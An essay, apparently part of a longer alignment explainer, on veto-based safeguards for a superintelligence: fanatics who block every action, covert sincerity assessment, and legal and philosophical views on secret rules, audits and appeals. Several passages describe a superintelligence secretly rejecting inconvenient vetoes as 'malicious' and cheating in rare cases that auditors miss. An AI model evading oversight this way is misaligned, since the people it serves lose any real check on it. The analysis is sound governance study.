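A cut-off would also exclude honest people. Someone who converted to a religion last year would lose the protection that a longtime believer has, and children born after the announcement would have no earlier values to protect. If the designers made an exception for children, parents could raise a child to hate the neighbours, and the child's hatred would be sincere. Many plans would raise questions that nobody had considered before the cut-off. The AI would have to work out what each person would have thought about those questions at the time, and two careful methods could give different answers.

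In a better version of the reply, the AI would consider why a person acquired a value instead of when. It would ask whether the person would have acquired the value if vetoes had never brought any reward. This would protect the sincere convert and catch both the pretender who joined a sect for the cakes and the man with the deposit. But the AI would have to simulate an alternative life, in which one chance friendship could change the result, and no observation could show whether the simulation was right.

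Even a perfect answer about causes would leave a moral question open. Kavka observes that a deliberately formed intention belongs to two acts, forming it and doing what is intended, and that the verdict can depend on which act we judge it by. An acquired principle can also be judged in two ways. Suppose a man joins the river's worshippers for money, comes to share their beliefs, and then lives by them for twenty years. He is an extortionist if we judge him by how he got the beliefs, but an honest objector if we judge him by what he would lose if the valley flooded. Plenty of ordinary convictions also have self-interested origins, such as those of a family that started going to church to get its children into a good school.

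### People who were spiteful all along

None of these refinements applies to someone who has wanted others to suffer since long before anyone thought of a veto rule. Thomas Cederborg argues that two such people would rule out every action under Davidad's guarantee. In his example, Gregg and Jeff both believe that heretics must suffer, and no reward would change either man's mind. They belong to incompatible religions, and each regards everyone outside his own as a heretic, so everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life therefore makes the world worse in Gregg's or Jeff's view. No Pareto improvement exists, so a superintelligence limited to Pareto improvements can do nothing.

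The fanatic in the cake example was easier to satisfy, because enough cake could make up for what his neighbours ate. Nothing would compensate Gregg and Jeff. People like them may be extremely rare, but the world has eight billion people. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of being that uncompromising, the probability that at least two such people exist would be 99.7 percent. At one in ten billion, it would still be 19 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the chance of a complete block, which also requires that the two people's definitions of heresy together cover everyone.

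Cederborg has another version that needs only one fanatic. Bob thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than one without superintelligence. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, refuses to be punished. The AI makes Dave worse off if it punishes him, and makes Bob worse off, by Bob's own account, if it doesn't. A participant in the forum debate at first gave only a 20 percent chance that people with such values would rule out every improvement, but later accepted that Bob's objection works against Davidad's original comparison with a world without superintelligence.

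Before conceding this, the participant argued, among other replies, that Bob's values might not survive reflection. If the AI used something like coherent extrapolated volition, a better-informed Bob might discover that his theology is false or his morality incoherent. Cederborg answers that every fanatic would have to change, not just a typical one. He also thinks Bob's conviction would be unusually stable, because Bob sees the failure to punish as making an AI unfit to rule, and he doesn't reach that view through a chain of reasoning that new facts could break.

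The strength of this answer depends on why people change their minds. Suppose there are 1,000 fanatics and each has a 99 percent chance of giving up the hostile value on reflection. If they change independently, the chance that all of them give it up is about 1 in 23,000. But if they would all change for the same reason, such as a moral truth that persuades anyone who understands it, the chance could be as high as 99 percent. Cederborg doubts that a moral truth would have this effect, since Bob could accept that his values conflict with objective morality and still prefer them. Cederborg also doesn't want designers to choose a method of reflection because it makes Bob harmless. They would then be rewriting his values instead of finding out what they are, and the same method might have unforeseen effects on everyone else.

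The participant also suggested that some acceptable deals might remain, because fanatics already trade with people they consider heretics and a superintelligence would have vast resources to offer. It could create a successor that couldn't punish Dave and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs, none of which would run the world. Cederborg replies that, to Bob, building an AI that can't punish is no better than declining to punish, and that creating many AIs is itself a decision about the world's fate. When one person insists on a particular outcome and another refuses it, more resources don't help, and a cleverer AI would only confirm that no deal exists.

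Another suggestion was to require a plan to be better for everyone than a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Bob couldn't then object to the AI's existence. But Cederborg points out that a slightly different fanatic might think an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and so object to the first thing it does. The participant found this second fanatic less convincing than Bob. This fanatic is more contrived, but the argument needs only one person like him.

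Mind reading could help a little. Cederborg accepts that some fanatics would back down when faced with real danger, and an accurate model could identify those who talk like Gregg but would take a deal. But it could not make Gregg himself willing to take one. The designers would have to overrule him knowing that he was sincere, which would break Davidad's guarantee.

Even reading minds might not be enough, because people without malice can make incompatible demands. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Long ago, builders used the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which has since fallen too. Intef believes that anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty. Neither wants to hurt anyone or to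 be paid, and most people would happily let either of them have his temple. A filter based on perfect mind reading would have to uphold both vetoes, so the superintelligence still couldn't act.

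## Would covert assessment of sincerity be legitimate?

Accurate mind reading would expose people who lie about why they object, though it could not reconcile Intef with Ahmose. The designers would then have to decide how much to tell the public. In the most secretive option, covert sincerity assessment, the superintelligence models a person's mind without telling them and judges whether their veto is sincere. The table compares this with two more open regimes.

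| Regime | What people know | What they can do if their veto fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly covert | They have a veto, and nobody tells them that the AI examines motives | Very little, since they don't know the real reason |
| Announced, with secret criteria | The AI examines motives, but they don't know what it looks for | Complain without knowing what to answer |
| Consented to, with a right of appeal | The AI examines motives on stated grounds, and they agreed to it | See the reasons and contest them |

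Even if the assessment is accurate in all three regimes, it could still be illegitimate, because being able to find out what people want doesn't give anyone the right to do so, or to rule on their vetoes on that basis. The wholly covert regime is hard to defend even for people who think secrecy is sometimes right. Hiding only some details of the test is easier to justify. Consent would also help, but people might not be free to refuse it.

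### A veto that its target can ignore

Secret assessment would undo the veto's main advantage, which is that people can stop an action without winning an argument with the AI.

Suppose one superintelligence rejects only malicious vetoes, while another rejects any veto it finds inconvenient and records it as malicious. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, because in both cases they see only that some actions go ahead despite a veto. Accurate assessment doesn't solve this, since an AI that can tell which vetoes are malicious can still reject the others. A ruler who secretly decides which vetoes count is not subject to a veto at all, because people can only ask it to stop and it can choose whether to agree.

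If the superintelligence covertly judged which vetoes were sincere, vetoes would work only as advice. Someone who trusts it to judge honestly might not mind, since even a trustworthy AI can misjudge what people value, and vetoes would alert it to its mistakes. But designers who trusted it that much would have had little reason to give people a veto. They could instead have a separate AI or a human tribunal judge sincerity. This helps only if the superintelligence can't influence the judge, and the public can't check that if it doesn't know the judge exists.

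The wholly covert regime would also require lies. When a lone veto fails, its holder will ask why. The AI could invent a fault in the paperwork, or the designers could announce a lottery that rejects one veto in twenty and secretly use it to reject the malicious ones. Either approach would deceive people about how their main safeguard works.

### Could the designers admit what they were doing?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes a test for this kind of secrecy that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle behind an action. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour to make its own territory continuous. If it announced this principle, other small states would unite against it. Kant took the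 plan's dependence on secrecy as a sign of injustice.

Taken literally, the test rules out too much. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, they would find nobody there, but keeping the date secret doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can pass the test by stating their principle more generally, as "the police may carry out raids without warning". American agencies rely on a similar principle when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The public can know and debate the rule that permits these refusals without knowing whether a particular document exists.

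But this repair lets a principle pass if its wording is vague enough. For example, "The AI may use whatever means best protect the public" would cause no outcry, yet it would permit covert mind reading.

The philosopher David Luban suggested that when publicity would defeat a policy, this indicates injustice only if the reaction that defeats it has at least some moral justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this test. Luban was writing about government officials, but his test also applies well to vetoes. If the designers published their criteria, extortionists would look for ways round them, and would have no justification for doing so. If the designers admitted that the AI models everyone's mind, many ordinary people would refuse to accept it, and some would have good reasons. Under Luban's test, it may be acceptable to hide the criteria from extortionists, but it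 is not acceptable to hide the assessment itself to avoid people's objections.

Luban's version also avoids a weakness in Kant's. *Affirmative principle of publicity* (2009) highlights Kant's remark that someone with "decisively superior power has no need to conceal its maxims". A superintelligence that nobody could resist could announce that it was going to ignore every veto, and its plan would still pass a test based only on whether publicity would defeat it. Luban's test is whether people would have good reason to object, which gives the right answer even when their objections are powerless.

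### Secret law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One is to keep the rules secret, and another is to publish rules that officials don't follow. Fuller thought that a government and its citizens have obligations to each other. The government tells citizens which rules it will apply, and they in turn have a reason to obey.

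A defender of secret criteria can reply that a filter doesn't order anybody to do anything. Nobody breaks a hidden law by casting a veto, and someone whose veto fails just doesn't get their way. This reply succeeds against the narrower principle in *Secret Government* (2021), that people should answer for breaking a law only if they knew it governed their conduct. A filter that imposed no fines would not violate that principle.

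Fuller's point about officials who don't follow the published rules is harder to answer. Under the public rule, everyone has a veto, but the rule in force gives one only to people with acceptable motives. People make plans based on the public rule. A family might turn down a good offer for its house in the valley because it believes any resident can stop the reservoir. If the only resident to object does so from spite, the family will lose the house, having relied on a protection it never had.

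The political philosopher John Rawls set out three requirements for rules that can serve as a public standard, and the three regimes differ in how well they meet them. The rules must not depend on people's ignorance of them, which rules out wholly covert assessment. People must be able to find out what the rules require, which is impossible if the criteria are secret. People must also be able to check whether others are complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this last requirement as applying to the overall level of compliance. For example, we can tell whether people generally refrain from littering without following each one. Nobody can check whether a given person would have vetoed without any prospect of payment, but a reliable overall error rate might be enough to meet this requirement.

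Rawls meant these requirements for basic principles of justice, so applying them to a filter is an extension. G. A. Cohen, another political philosopher, rejected them even for principles of justice. If a husband says his back hurts too much to wash up, his wife can't measure the pain, so she can't check whether he is doing his fair share of the housework. Cohen thought that justice still requires him to do his share, even if his wife has to rely on his honest effort. But the couple trust each other and have roughly equal power. People subject to a superintelligence have much more reason to want rules they can check.

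### Freedom of thought and mental privacy

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly by the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, explains that international law protects thought absolutely, even in emergencies. Governments may never interfere with what people think, even to protect others, though they may limit what people say for that reason. If covert assessment violates this right, its benefits to others can't justify it.

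Shaheed describes the scope of the right to freedom of thought as "largely underdeveloped", and courts have rarely applied it. Two of the elements his report proposes are relevant here: the right not to be forced to reveal one's thoughts, and the right not to be punished for them, whether real or inferred.

In covert assessment, the AI infers a person's motives from letters, purchases and past behaviour, without making them answer any questions. But if its conclusions are as revealing as a full confession, a right not to be forced to confess gives people little protection. Still, people judge one another's motives every day, and criminal courts do so routinely, so a right to mental privacy can't forbid all such inferences.

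Shaheed suggests telling legitimate persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the influence, whether one side had much more power, and whether there was harm. These questions are about changing people's thoughts, but they also make sense for reading them. Wholly covert assessment does badly on the first three, whether or not it causes harm. Announcing the assessment removes the concealment but not the difference in power.

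The newest international standard is a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It emphasises human dignity, rights and freedoms, according to UN News (2025), and Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it covers products from design to disposal but is not legally binding. The recommendation is mainly about devices that record or alter brain activity, which a superintelligence might not need. UNESCO warns that data from which others can infer mental states can travel round the world in milliseconds. That concern applies even without such devices, because a superintelligence could infer mental states from almost any record of a person's life.

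Whether a filter also *punishes* thoughts depends on what it does to the people it catches. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, rejects the usual explanations of why the law leaves thoughts alone, which are that they are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. A firm intention to kill can be at least as dangerous as reckless driving, it can be seriously wrong, and sometimes it can be proved. Mendlow's own explanation combines two principles:

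1. People have a right not to have others directly and forcibly manipulate their minds.
2. The state may punish something only if it could, in principle, use direct force to prevent it.

The state may punish theft because it may physically stop a thief. Since it may not reach into a person's mind to remove a murderous intention, it may not punish that intention alone.

By this reasoning, a filter may not fine people or take away their future vetoes for spite. Simply rejecting a spiteful veto seems different, because the AI can let the reservoir go ahead without changing anything in the objector's mind. A filter accurate enough to catch nearly all liars doesn't need penalties to deter them.

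A critic could answer that the rejection is itself a punishment. If two neighbours cast identical vetoes against the same reservoir, the filter may uphold one and reject the other solely because of what each neighbour thinks. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, Mendlow takes seriously a similar complaint, that hate-crime and terrorism laws punish malevolent intentions under the guise of punishing conduct. But a veto is a power over other people, and the law often makes such powers depend on motive. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of the worker's race. On balance, rejecting a spiteful veto looks more like this limit on employers than like a punishment for spite.

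People might still police their own thoughts. Wallace-Wolf (2021) argues in *Think Again* that everyone has a moral interest in thinking, which includes forming beliefs and intentions that turn out to be odious. A man who knows that the AI looks for resentment might avoid books that could make him angry, or stop asking himself whether his neighbours have treated him unfairly. People who don't know about the assessment have no reason to censor themselves, which counts in favour of the wholly covert regime, but only until they find out.

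The models might also matter morally. To predict what someone would do in a world without payments, a superintelligence might simulate that person in so much detail that the simulation could itself think and suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called the mistreatment of such simulations "mind crime". If the AI ran a hundred detailed simulations for each of a million vetoes, it could create and delete a hundred million simulated people. Nobody knows whether a simulation could have experiences, and an AI may not need that much detail, since people often predict a friend's answer without recreating the friend's mind. A cautious designer would require the simplest model that works, but outsiders couldn't enforce that requirement if the modelling were secret.

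### The case for keeping the test secret

The classic defence of secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who judged actions by their effects on everyone's happiness. He thought that an occasional lie could do good, but that if everyone accepted this, the general feeling against lying would weaken and people would lie too much. He concluded that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

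Sidgwick's critics found this repugnant. The philosopher Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if consequences make an action right, and publicity changes the consequences, some actions will be right only while hardly anyone knows about them. *Publicity in morality*, a reply to their paper, acknowledges that they still see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

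A hidden sincerity test fits Sidgwick's pattern well. It works best while nobody is preparing for it, because people who know about it may acquire the values needed to pass. If the test is accurate, honest objectors lose nothing and extortionists lose only what they would have taken from others. If a superintelligence had a cure that would save a thousand lives a day, an extortionist who held out for a month would cause about 30,000 deaths. Anyone who insists on openness has to explain why letting the extortionist know how the AI judged him would justify those deaths.

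The more accurate the test is, the less it needs secrecy. Knowing the criteria doesn't help a liar if the AI can tell that he is lying. It helps only those who are willing and able to change what they really want, and those who look for other people with sincere objections. Secrecy might discourage the first group, but the second need only guess that principled vetoes succeed.

Keeping the test wholly secret could also leave people exposed to extortion. In the cake example, suppose the AI proposes an equal split, and the pretender tells his nine neighbours he will veto it unless each of them gives him one of their two cakes. They believe anyone can block the plan, and they can't tell whether he hates them enough to do it. Each would rather keep one cake than none, so they all comply, and he ends up with eleven without casting a veto. If they had known the AI would see through him, they could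 have ignored the threat. The extortionist who is holding up the cure would also have less reason to try if he knew he would fail. Protecting the public is the best reason for having the test, and it is also a reason to announce that the test exists.

Sidgwick's argument also requires the secret to be kept. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that it gets out, it is more likely than not to get out within 35 years, and the chance within a century is 87 percent. Once it was out, people would have reason to doubt every past rejection, including the correct ones. A superintelligence might keep secrets far better than humans do, but then nobody would ever discover if it was misusing the test.

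Covert assessment would have a further drawback even if it stayed secret. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, observes that theories like Sidgwick's separate what people have good evidence to believe from what they morally ought to believe. If someone correctly inferred from the pattern of rejections that the AI was reading minds, the designers would have to persuade them that they were mistaken.

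A more modest defence comes from criminal law. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes rules that tell the public how to behave from rules that tell officials how to decide. He imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each hearing only the rules meant for them. The public hears that crime is forbidden, while judges hear not to punish anyone who committed a crime under a serious threat. The law then deters as many people as possible and still treats those who gave in with compassion. In reality, people learn about the judges' rule, and some will give in to threats more readily because of it.

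In this example the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. Dan-Cohen points out that people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. With a covert filter, the hidden rule is harsher. The public rule gives everyone a veto, but the hidden one takes some vetoes away, so people whose vetoes fail have good reason to complain.

Designers could announce that vetoes cast for payment or from spite will fail, but privately instruct the AI to reject a veto only when the evidence of malice is overwhelming. Extortionists would fear the strict public rule, while the lenient private rule would benefit veto-holders whose motives were doubtful. This might not last, because people could work out the real threshold from the pattern of decisions, a weakness that Dan-Cohen recognises even in the imaginary world. Dan-Cohen concludes that separating the public rule from the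 private one is compatible with the rule of law, but stops short of calling it legitimate because it leaves real moral dilemmas.

### Agreeing in advance to a hidden test

People often consent to tests whose details they don't know. Students agree to sit an exam without seeing the questions, and athletes agree to drug tests without knowing the dates. The public could likewise agree to let the superintelligence examine veto-holders' motives by undisclosed methods. Someone who didn't know whether they would become an honest objector, an extortionist or an extortionist's victim would have good reason to accept, provided they trusted the test.

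The agreement would have to be specific. Athletes know which substances are banned, even if they don't know when they will be tested. A veto-holder would similarly need to know which motives disqualify a veto, what information the AI may look at, and what happens if the AI rejects the veto.

It is less clear who would have to agree. If the designers required everyone's consent, a single fanatic could block the filter by refusing. If they held a referendum, the majority would be giving up the mental privacy of people who had voted no. Individual vetoes were attractive because they protect people from majorities, so it would be strange to let a majority decide whose vetoes count. Freedom of thought is also an individual right, which other people can't waive on someone's behalf.

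The designers could instead ask each person separately for consent and make the assessment a condition of having a veto. But refusing would leave a person with no protection against the most powerful system ever built, so their consent would hardly be free.

A fairer offer would let people who refuse the assessment prove their case with ordinary evidence. Even then, refusal would arouse suspicion. Suppose 10 of 100 veto-holders are malicious and all 10 refuse, as do 10 of the 90 honest ones because they value their privacy. Half of those who refuse are then malicious, compared with a tenth of all veto-holders. If the filter counts refusal as evidence of malice, more honest people will agree to be assessed to avoid suspicion. Once only five honest people still refuse, two-thirds of the refusers are malicious, which makes those five look even more suspicious. To keep the choice free, the designers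 would have to exclude refusal as evidence and accept that the filter would catch fewer extortionists.

### How courts judge sincerity in the open

American courts have long had to decide whether people mean what they say about their religion. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the government had prosecuted the leaders of the "I AM" religious movement for fraud because they raised money by claiming, among other things, that they could heal incurable diseases. The trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the defendants honestly believed their claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed that a jury may not judge the truth of religious beliefs.

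A veto filter that followed *Ballard* could assess whether a woman really believes that the river is sacred, but not whether the river is sacred. This restriction would matter more for a superintelligence than for a jury, since it might be very confident that her theology was false. Justice Robert Jackson doubted that anyone could keep the two questions apart. He thought jurors who found a belief incredible would conclude that nobody could really hold it, and he would have dropped the case to stop courts examining people's faith at all. A machine that accurately modelled her mind could avoid the jurors' mistake, but this wouldn't resolve Jackson's other concern about whether the state should conduct such examinations.

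The Ballards knew the charge, heard the evidence in public and could appeal, and wholly covert assessment would offer none of these protections. The Supreme Court later overturned their convictions because the courts had kept women off the jury.

Cases about men who refused military service on religious grounds are a closer analogy to the veto, because the men were asking for an exemption. The FBI investigated their sincerity and kept its files confidential. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that objectors had no right to see the full files but should receive a fair summary of the damaging information. It overturned a conviction in *Simmons v. United States* (1955) because the government had not provided such a summary. The people running a filter could adopt the same compromise by keeping their methods secret but telling each objector, in enough detail to allow a reply, why they doubt the objection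 is sincere.

### A lie detector at the border

From 2016 to 2019, the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested software for questioning travellers. An animated border guard asked travellers about their trip, and the software looked for signs of lying in their faces. The public knew the project existed but could see little of how it worked, so it resembled the announced regime with secret criteria.

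De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains that Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency in charge of the project for documents about it. The agency withheld many of them to protect commercial interests. In 2021 the EU's General Court faulted part of the refusal but largely accepted the commercial argument. According to ARTICLE 19's *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition*, the court reasoned that the documents concerned an early stage of the work, so the public interest in seeing them didn't outweigh the commercial harm. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

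A reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She answered honestly, but the software judged four of her sixteen answers to be false. She learned this only by making a formal request for her data. A traveller who didn't think to ask would never have known the result or had a chance to dispute it.

In 2024, however, the same court ruled that the public must have access to technical standards for toy safety, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reports. The dispute again concerned the exception for commercial interests, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024) shows. The standards formed part of EU law, and people need to be able to find out what the law is.

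A working veto filter's criteria would be more like the toy standards than research documents, because they would determine what people are entitled to. But a private company might well build the superintelligence and claim the criteria as a trade secret. The need to stop extortionists wouldn't justify that secrecy, because its purpose would be commercial.

### Auditors, sealed criteria and appeals

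Independent auditors could inspect the filter's decisions without publishing its methods. If 1 percent of the vetoes the superintelligence rejects are honest, auditors who check 300 rejections at random have a 95 percent chance of examining at least one wrongful rejection. But if they recognise only one in ten of the wrongful rejections they examine, their chance of finding any falls to 26 percent.

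Random checks are also poor at catching rare abuses. If the AI cheats only once in 10,000 rejections, when an action matters most to it, the same 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of including that case. The auditors should examine every rejection that allowed a major action to go ahead. They could also have volunteers with known motives submit vetoes to test the filter, although a superintelligence that models minds might know which vetoes were tests. Auditors who read the AI's models of people's minds would invade those people's privacy a second time.

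Designers could also fix the criteria in advance and disclose them later, as governments do when they declassify documents. They would write down the criteria, add a random string of characters and publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once the designers release it, anyone can check that the two match. The AI couldn't rewrite its criteria afterwards to justify a decision. In case a superintelligence could find two texts with the same hash, the designers should also leave sealed copies with several independent custodians.

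Sealing the criteria proves what the rule was, but not that the AI followed it, so the AI would also have to keep records of each decision that auditors could compare with the rule. Disclosure after ten years may bring an honest objector an apology or compensation, but the valley will already be under water. Disclosure also shows extortionists the old criteria, which will help them if the new ones are similar.

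Appeals could help before the damage is done, but the judges might be worse at the task than the AI. Suppose the AI rejects 100 vetoes, 90 malicious and 10 honest, and everyone appeals to a human tribunal that judges motives correctly three times in four. On average, the tribunal reinstates 22.5 malicious vetoes and 7.5 honest ones, a ratio of three to one. If only one of the 100 rejected vetoes is honest, the ratio is 33 to one. The more accurate the AI is, the more harm such an appeal does. But outsiders can't confirm that the AI is that accurate, and doubt about its accuracy is one of the main reasons to allow appeals.

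The tribunal could check whether the AI used only the information that people had agreed to, whether it applied the sealed criteria, and whether the objector received a fair summary of the case against them. Humans can answer these questions without second-guessing motives. If the summary had to leave something out, a lawyer with access to the secret material could argue for the objector, as special advocates do in British national security cases. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that a special advocate isn't sufficient unless the person also learns enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate.

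Any appeal takes time, and delay is valuable to an extortionist, as German companies and American class-action lawyers found. While the tribunal decides, the superintelligence could go ahead with actions it can undo. But it can't undo the destruction of a sacred site by a reservoir, so even a malicious veto would block the reservoir until the tribunal rules.
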